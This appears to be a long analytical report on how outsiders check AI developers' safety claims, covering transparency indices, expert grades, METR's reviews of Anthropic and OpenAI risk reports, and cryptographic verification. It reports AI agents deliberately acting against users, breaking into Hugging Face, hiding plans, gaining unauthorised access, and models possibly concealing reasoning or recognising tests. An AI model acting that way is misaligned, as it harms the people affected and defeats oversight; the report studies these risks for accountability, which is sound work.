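The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety, from the data and computing power that go into a model to its effects on the economy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Two of the researchers also worked on the White House scores, whose method came from the first edition of the index, so the two projects are not fully independent.

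The 17-point fall in one year may partly reflect changes to the test, as well as greater secrecy among companies. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025, the team added indicators on how companies acquire data and how people use their models, among other topics, and merged or split some of the old ones. It also "raise[d] the bar for several indicators", according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

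The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney lowered the average considerably. Every company in the index submitted a report on itself in 2024, but six did not in 2025. The researchers compiled the information for those six and may have missed things that the companies' own staff would have found.

Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies from the previous edition scored lower, with losses ranging from 2 points for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. The published averages don't show how much of the decline came from companies disclosing less and how much from the new indicators. Scoring the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators would help to separate the two.

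The index's findings on safety tests are more useful here than the average score. Companies usually published some evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Only some let third parties evaluate a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If Norvane's training data included the questions from a public safety test, N4 might refuse every one of them but answer the same questions when they are reworded, and a reader who saw only the perfect result couldn't tell.

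The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one. If they are right, public scoring may raise the worst performers among the large companies to an average level but have little effect beyond that.

The 2025 edition came out that December and appears to be the most recent. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several large developers, is planning a progress report of its own.

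### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. It gives a panel of experts a file of evidence on each company to grade, rather than adding up yes-or-no answers. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains.

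No company scored above a C+. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33. The scorecard gives OpenAI a C for its 2.28, but another passage in the same report calls this a C+. The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it.

This method can account for things a checklist would miss, such as a policy that looks good on paper but has been undermined by the company in practice. Meta, for instance, got reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but the reviewers marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. However, the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can see the evidence but not how far the experts disagreed about it. Wang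 and colleagues, by contrast, disclosed that their two scorers differed on almost a quarter of the scores.

Besides what companies say about themselves, the evidence includes news reports, lawsuits, and the results of safety benchmarks run by universities and non-profits. xAI got an F for current harms partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors, something no company would volunteer in a system card. Benchmarks that outsiders run on a public model provide some check on how it behaves, but they reveal nothing about the tests the company ran before release.

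The Institute also sent each company a survey, and five of the nine replied. Some answers were more candid than the usual public documents. In response to a direct question, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body, which the Institute recorded under serious incident reporting. Most of the Hiroshima reports contain nothing as specific and unflattering as this answer.

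The reviewers' conclusions about outside checks were similar to those of the transparency index. They found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing was complete only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

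The index has other weaknesses as a measure of verification. It counts a report to the Hiroshima framework in a company's favour, though the OECD does not check whether such reports are true. It also gives credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone could run a very careful company and still disagree with that call. The Institute campaigns on AI risk, so its grades partly reflect whether a company shares its outlook.

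The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which is the biggest limit of its scores.

### Why the same company gets different marks

The table sets the four sets of scores side by side for some of the best-known developers.

| Company | White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (SaferAI) | Transparency, 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Safety practice, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
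|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | Middle group | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Middle group | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | Middle group | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Middle group | Not scored |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | No framework to grade | 95 out of 100 | Not scored |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 14 out of 100 | F |
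| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No framework to grade | Bottom group | F |

The middle group in the transparency index averaged 36 out of 100, and the bottom group averaged 15.

OpenAI's 83% and its 33% from SaferAI could both be fair because they reflect different standards, but either score alone could mislead a reader about how well the company was doing. To get 83%, OpenAI needed to publish some evidence that it had taken the steps it promised the White House. SaferAI would have given that mark only to a framework close to the standards of the nuclear industry.

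IBM disclosed more about its models than any other company in the history of the transparency index, including answers to six questions that no other company answered. But METR does not count it among the companies with a framework for severe risks. IBM's score of 95 on the index would rightly impress a customer who wants to know what data went into a model, but it would not help someone who is worried about biological weapons.

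Scorers can disagree even when they assess the same subject. SaferAI placed Meta's framework one point above Google DeepMind's because Meta made more explicit commitments to model how its systems could cause harm and to monitor them after release. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for this domain, but its reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Some of the difference may come from newer versions of the frameworks, and the rest comes from judgement. A one-point lead across 65 criteria is also not strong evidence that one framework is better.

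Rankings are most reliable when the gap is large and several scorers find it. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in three of the four columns, and xAI and Mistral did badly in every column where they were scored. This is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about safety than xAI and Mistral do. It is weaker evidence that they are safer, because the scorers all read many of the same documents, and a false statement in one document could raise a company's score in every column.

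### Do scores reward paperwork?

A company can raise its score by improving its practices or by rewording its documents, and rewording is much cheaper. Suppose Norvane's framework got 18% from SaferAI, the median score. In one afternoon, its lawyers rewrite the passages behind ten of the 65 criteria, changing "may" to "will" and adding some detail, so that each rises from 25% to 75%. If all the criteria counted equally, Norvane would now have about 26% and would overtake G42 for third place without having run any extra tests. SaferAI accepts that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

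The new wording would still have some value, because Norvane could break a promise that it "will" hire outside testers but not one that it "may". That value depends on someone eventually finding out that the company broke its promise, which the people who compile scores from public documents cannot do themselves.

There is fairly good evidence that scoring leads companies to disclose more. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and 14 did. According to Wan and colleagues, these companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for about half of their points. The companies first published this information in reports they wrote for the index, so they probably would not have published it otherwise. Some companies also set up internal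 processes for preparing the reports.

However, the new disclosures were mostly about human labour in creating training data, computing power, and the rules for using models, rather than safety testing, where a candid answer could do a company more harm. Some were easy to make, such as a statement that a company did not use human labour for its data. The companies had also chosen to take part, so they were probably more willing to disclose than those that refused. The effect did not last at every company, as AI21 later disclosed nothing about computing power and energy.

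Scores can also be useful to people outside the companies. Wang and colleagues describe research on a similar index of technology and telecommunications companies. The research drew on internal documents and interviews with staff at 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use to put pressure on companies. An AI company may likewise find news coverage of a failing grade harder to ignore than a complaint about its 40-page framework.

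Critics are right that the scores measure paperwork, but they are too pessimistic about the scores' effects. The scores have brought some information into the open, and they make it embarrassing for a company to publish nothing. They don't show that any company tested its models more carefully or protected them better as a result.

Scorers could reduce the problem by recording whose statement supports each point. If Norvane reported that outsiders had red-teamed N4, it might get half a point for the statement and the other half once the testers confirmed it under their own name. This would need no access to Norvane's records, since the testers could publish a sentence saying which version they had tested and when. It would also give companies a reason to let their testers speak publicly. No company could have earned the second half of any point when researchers scored the White House pledges,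 because they accepted only the companies' own documents as evidence.

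## Independent reviews with access to non-public information

Reviewers who can read a company's internal records can check claims that scorers have to accept, but they have done this for only a small part of what developers publish. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least six reviews of a developer's safety report or the work behind one, five about Anthropic and one about OpenAI. None of the six examined a company's answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire or its adherence to the Seoul commitments.

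METR usually agreed with the company that the risk was low, but it was often much less convinced by the company's evidence. It also had to accept many of the underlying facts without verifying them.

### Outside assessment at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party assessment as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, by their demanding definition, "does not yet exist". Most outside evaluators could query a model as any customer could, but could not see how the company had trained it or what staff knew about its faults. A few got early or privileged access. A small but growing number of projects with government institutes also included access to internal documents and chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

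Companies and evaluators usually negotiated terms case by case in confidential contracts, so readers rarely knew whether an evaluator had been free to publish a bad result. The company could also influence when the evaluation took place, what it covered and whether it was disclosed. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. If Norvane, the invented developer, reports that "external experts" tested its model N4, readers cannot contact those experts to ask which version they tested.

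Most assessments also looked at a system only once, and companies frequently changed their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Evaluators mostly studied what models could do and, increasingly, whether they tended to deceive people. They paid much less attention to the protections around a model, how the company made decisions about risk, or the quality of its safety culture. Companies and evaluators usually didn't publish a substantive threat model, which explains who might cause harm and how. Without one, a reader can't judge whether a test covered the most likely route to disaster.

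Brundage and colleagues found some promising exceptions. They counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels. They also mentioned an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on its gpt-oss model. Three of their many co-authors work at METR, so the first judgement is not entirely impartial. But METR described its access and disagreements in enough detail for readers to form their own view.

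### How METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run of the kind of risk report it might later require of itself. The report considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It covered nine routes to harm, such as a model leaving hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. The argument relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

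METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft critique by another team at Anthropic, samples of data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model to conceal an ability and had not withheld anything a researcher would consider essential.

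To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview gives little protection against a misleading answer, especially if people with something awkward to report are less likely to volunteer.

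Checking the assumptions nevertheless revealed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make a model's reasoning look more reassuring than it should, because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information on the subject in the system card for another model. Readers of the original public documents could not have found this error, and Anthropic found it only because METR asked.

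METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although those estimates affected its view of what Opus 4 could do. It also had only Anthropic's word that nobody at the company had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report. In its main remaining disagreement with Anthropic, METR argued that Opus 4 might act on bad motives without spelling them out, and might recognise a test without visibly thinking about it. Either would weaken the tests Anthropic relied on. METR considered this unlikely to matter much, because the model's abilities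 were so limited.

The reviewers also compared the redacted report with the original and found that Anthropic had made relatively small cuts, marked each one where it occurred, and had reasonable grounds for them. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some redacted material about the differences between models. Such a review addresses a weakness in the Seoul commitments, which let a company withhold results without telling anyone. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but an outsider who had seen them could tell readers which ones mattered to the conclusion.

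### OpenAI's narrower invitation

Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that such models carry a different kind of risk, because determined attackers can retrain them to remove their protections and the company cannot take them back. Before releasing the model, OpenAI therefore retrained it as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach what the company calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. Repeating these experiments would have taken a lot of resources, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead.

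METR (2025) was one of the reviewers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI initially gave the reviewers an early draft of its research paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model on which it had already tried the method.

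METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Some of the resulting changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of one biology test because an earlier version had overestimated their performance. This test could have influenced whether OpenAI classed a model as High, since the company's earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests.

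OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's breakdown adds up to eight. The difference is probably the one urgent item that METR considered only partly addressed, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it makes this decision through a "holistic process". When METR followed up, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

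METR could therefore confirm that OpenAI had improved its experiments, but not that the results met the company's own safety threshold.

### Right about the risk, weak on the evidence

In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had revised the report between 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places.

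Its May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model, that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) thought the survey had too few respondents, badly framed questions and answer options too coarse to reveal much. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that an outsider could detect only by comparing the summary with the answers. More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

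METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which took the planned changes into account, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

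A company in this position could truthfully announce that an independent reviewer had agreed with it. Customers would probably take this as an endorsement of the report, even though the reviewer had agreed for other reasons. The distinction will matter more as models improve, because a method that reached the right answer by luck may give the same reassuring answer again if the next model is dangerous.

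Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. One of its main claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (pursuing aims the developer did not intend) that nobody has noticed. The report includes a review of this claim by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review can hardly count as an outside opinion.

METR provided an independent review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they were not confident that the methods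 used would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is a good argument for reviews of this kind, because someone who scored the public report would have given Anthropic's monitoring too much credit, however carefully they read it. Yet the October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could compare it with the public text and test its logic, but could not establish whether the internal version was accurate.

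Anthropic gave another METR team much more information for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The team received a private version of the report and extensive other data. These data included scores for unreleased models and interviews with Anthropic's researchers, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A companion study concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR again agreed that the models existing on 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

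This is the closest any of the six reviews comes to testing the Seoul requirement that someone should be able to tell when a model has breached a threshold. METR had unusually good access, but its conclusion went only as far as "plausible". Part of the difficulty may be how Anthropic words its thresholds. One refers to "dramatic acceleration", and two people could look at the same doubling in speed and disagree about whether it was dramatic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had apparently passed that threshold.

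### Who decides what the public reads

The developer had some control over publication in every review whose terms METR has described, but the terms varied. In 2025 Anthropic checked the sabotage review for confidential information under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. OpenAI had to approve the gpt-oss review before METR could publish it. METR kept its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the company's paper. The deleted passage was about OpenAI's response to the request for clear thresholds, an issue on which METR remained dissatisfied.

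Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October 2026 review. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's rights were narrower in November, when it could redact non-public information but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

A veto can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. Suppose Norvane commissions six reviews and blocks two that find its safety reports inadequate. The public sees four favourable reviews, each of which can truthfully state that Norvane changed nothing. Anthropic let METR publish some severe criticism, which is evidence that it does not use its rights this way, but that evidence comes only from published reviews. Announcing each review when it begins would solve most of the problem,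 because people would notice if one never came out.

METR also did not state in either of its 2025 reviews whether the developer paid for the work, so readers cannot apply the usual test of whether a reviewer gets too much of its income from one client. One sentence would be enough to disclose this, even if there was no payment.

The table arranges the six reviews by assurance level. Brundage and colleagues assigned a level only to the 2025 sabotage review. The other placements come from applying that group's criteria to what METR reported about its access, and some are debatable.

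| Assurance level | What METR reviewed, and when | What the reviewers saw | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below AAL-1 | OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, October 2025 | A draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from another model, but not the risk thresholds | OpenAI had addressed five of six urgent recommendations, and part of the sixth |
| Below AAL-1 | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report only | Risk was low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
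| AAL-1 | Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal critique, test data, written answers and one staff interview | Risk was low, with three significant criticisms of the argument |
| AAL-1 | Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials | Evidence was generally clear, but needed more analysis in places |
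| AAL-1 | Automated research section of Anthropic's February report, May 2026 | Non-public materials, some from an earlier review | Risk was very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | Automated research section of Anthropic's August report, November 2026 | A private version of the report, extensive internal data and interviews with researchers | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

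Even the reviews at AAL-1 mostly tested whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, and did less to confirm the evidence itself. This is still valuable, since a bad argument from true facts can be as dangerous as a false statement. But METR often took the figures in these reports from the company, so a figure's inclusion doesn't show that it was independently confirmed.

These reviews also do not confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI told the OECD. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers privacy, content labelling, governance and many other topics that METR had no reason to examine. Anthropic could fairly cite METR's work as outside scrutiny of its risk assessments, but METR has not checked whether the company has kept each of its Seoul commitments.

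### Tests of models and investigations of companies

Much of the other work that outsiders do with special access examines models rather than developers' disclosures. When the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests a model before release, it learns how the model behaves, but this testing does not by itself establish whether the developer described its own tests accurately or left some out.

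The institutes have some advantages over private reviewers, since they don't depend on developers for fees and can publish their own findings. While testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for instance, the British institute reported an incident that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had yet to assess. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to match the industry's pace. They would prefer private auditors, with governments setting the rules and punishing careless work.

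OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed the safety of each other's systems. Competitors have skills and computing power that few independent evaluators can match, and they know from experience where a model is likely to fail. However, each has a commercial interest in finding faults in the other's product, and also a reason to be lenient, because the other company is about to test its systems in return. Like the government tests, these exercises examined systems and did not audit what either company had reported about them.

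METR has also tried to assess whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside a company might intentionally cause harm. According to the post in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public version, but they had no editorial control.

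The pilot documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported. It also partly corrected the imbalance that Brundage and colleagues had noticed between the study of models and the study of organisations. But METR did its own assessment of one kind of risk over a single month and did not check each company's published claims. It could find that a company had a serious problem without establishing whether the company had been honest about it in its system cards.

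### Money, secrets, experts and goodwill

Cost is a poor reason for a frontier developer to refuse a review. Four AAL-1 audits a year would cost $2.4 million at the high end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. That is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. The cost would be harder for a small developer to bear, but a small developer is less likely to have a model that needs a review.

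Time is a harder constraint, because a review can be out of date when it is published. METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. By then, Anthropic had published a system card for another model, Opus 5.5. A finding that the July models were low-risk doesn't automatically apply to later ones. Reviewers can shorten the delay by starting before the company finishes its report, as METR did in 2025. They can also keep the same access from one report to the next, so that they need to examine only what has changed.

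Companies also worry about leaks. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's companion study on the speed of Anthropic's research. McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive, and because revealing exactly what was driving the speedup might help other developers go faster, which would make the dangers worse. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. METR stated that the redacted material included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

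These are good reasons to keep details from the public, but they don't justify keeping them from reviewers. One way to limit the danger is to start with a small team, as METR did with Anthropic's material in 2025 before relaxing the restriction. For the November study, Anthropic could let a second group of reviewers see the unredacted version under the same rules. Competitors would learn nothing from this, and the public would no longer depend on a single organisation's reading of the evidence.

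That second group may be hard to find. METR carried out all six reviews in the table, although OpenAI also consulted others on gpt-oss. If METR has a blind spot, all six reviews probably share it. Reviewing every report would also be difficult. If all twelve companies with a safety framework published risk reports as often as Anthropic does, there would be between 24 and 48 to review every year. METR completed six reviews in just over a year, and three of those covered only one section of a report.

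AI is not yet a reliable substitute for experts, though it may eventually do much of the reading. In August 2026, METR had to use OpenAI's models to analyse the records of an incident in which the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. These models were similar to the ones under investigation. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the analysis was "very credulous" and was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to increase the supply of human auditors, but the programme would take time to produce results.

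The same investigation shows how much reviewers depend on a company's goodwill. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave access to two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. OpenAI set the terms, limited them to one week of a two-month episode, and let them into its offices for only a few days, though it invited them back when their first data proved insufficient. It also supplied the AI they used for the analysis, worth about $400,000 at list prices. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the episode. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

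METR had already called for independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The limited investigation OpenAI allowed was still better than none, since the outsiders' 91-page report revealed details of how the agents had coordinated and tried to keep their plans secret. But a company can greatly influence what outsiders find by choosing which week they may examine.

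METR has criticised Anthropic despite depending on goodwill for access. It told Anthropic in May that the company's evidence was inadequate and in October that the company's report was far from adequate, and it still received extensive access for the review it published in November. Companies can also learn from preparing material for outside reviewers. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set it had missed in an earlier search for security incidents. The set included a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, which Anthropic then disclosed.

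These benefits go to companies that agree to a review and to the people who rely on their reports. A developer that expects a damning review can decline it. The reviews in the table cover two developers, both of which had decided they could tolerate the result.

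## Technical ways to check a claim without revealing secrets

When METR reviews a report that the public can read only in part, everyone else has to trust METR. For some claims, outsiders can instead check a mathematical proof or a computer chip's signature while the developer keeps its secrets. Norvane, the invented developer, has to keep the weights of its model N4 secret, and its auditor has to keep the test questions secret from Norvane. A customer may still want proof that N4 got the score Norvane reports and is the model answering the customer's questions.

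Companies sometimes test one version of a model and release another. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high score for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta acknowledged that the tested model was an "experimental chat version", and Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* (2025) described reports from users that the released model behaved differently. The score did not measure safety, but a developer could also run a safety test on one version and release another without disclosing it.

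### Fixing the file in advance

A cryptographic commitment is a short string of characters published as a fingerprint of a file. A program called a hash function computes the string from a file of any size. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly make two files with the same string.

Norvane could publish the fingerprint of N4's weights on 1 June without revealing the weights. An auditor who later receives a file from Norvane can compute the file's fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. The auditor can likewise publish a fingerprint of its questions and pass mark before the test, then show afterwards that it changed neither. If the file is short, it should include a long random number, because otherwise someone could fingerprint every plausible pass mark and look for a match.

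Fingerprints alone would have exposed Norvane's false statement that outside experts had examined its final model. If the experts had published the fingerprint of the model they tested, and Norvane had published the fingerprint of the model it released, anyone could have seen that the two differed. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as compressing the model to run faster, but the company would at least have to explain it.

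A commitment doesn't show what anyone did with the file, so Norvane could commit to ten versions of N4, test them all and mention only the best.

The commitment also depends on the hash function remaining secure. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) discusses two attacks found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, one on the HAWK signature scheme and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither target is a hash function, but a developer whose commitments must last for years could sensibly publish fingerprints from two unrelated hash functions in case one is broken.

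### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to let a developer and an auditor run a test together without trusting each other. With Norvane's model, their method would work like this:

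1. The enclave starts up, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software inside it, using a key that nobody can extract.
2. Norvane checks the statement and sends N4 in encrypted form, which only the enclave can unlock. The auditor does the same with its questions and grading program.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The enclave signs a record linking that result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the record goes into a public log.

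Norvane never sees the questions, and its weights stay hidden from the auditor. If the questions exist only in encrypted form and the enclave logs every run before it starts, Norvane also can't secretly run the test four times and report only the best score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. The enclaves could not use a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At those speeds, a 1,000-token answer would take about nine minutes in the enclave and about five seconds on a GPU.

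Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but this is for an ordinary processor relative to the GPU and leaves out the cost of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times. In 2025, however, such enclaves could not span several GPUs, and many of the largest models need more than one.

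The researchers also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed version scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test, while the original scored 58.9%. The enclave can certify that it made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two are equally safe. If Norvane tests a compressed N4 and serves the full one, the signed result applies to a model that its customers don't use.

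Everyone must also trust the company that provides the hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, which is also a frontier developer, so if the same system tested an Amazon model, Amazon would be vouching for its own result. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on hardware from two vendors makes a false result harder to produce, but it also creates a second place where the weights could be stolen.

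Developers have other reasons to adopt enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents them as a way to protect model weights and user data. Auditors may therefore be able to use equipment that developers have already bought for security.

### Proving the calculation

Norvane can run N4 on its own machines and use a zero-knowledge proof to convince outsiders that it did the calculation correctly. The outsiders do not have to trust a chip maker, and they learn nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

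A small algebra example shows how someone can check a long calculation without repeating it. Suppose Norvane claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) always equals x² + 4x + 1. Both sides equal 6 when x is 1, but they differ for every other x, such as x = 10, where they are 132 and 141. A checker who picks x at random from a million numbers therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error.

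A language model's calculation has far more steps, but the principle is similar. Norvane commits to the intermediate numbers and expresses the rules connecting them as equations of this kind. A wrong number anywhere makes an equation fail at almost every point. A hash of Norvane's commitments determines which points to check, so Norvane cannot choose points that would hide an error. Random masking hides the weights.

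South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to test results. They proved that a model had produced particular outputs on a dataset, then combined these proofs to show that it had achieved a stated accuracy or fairness score, while keeping its weights private. The main obstacle was the time needed to generate the proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B.

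The same paper describes a check that needs much less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along one path through the network, which take 12 milliseconds to check. The guarantee is weaker because an error may lie outside that path. The developer must also reveal the weights along the path.

Full proofs became much faster in 2026. On 2 November Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens need about nine seconds of processing.

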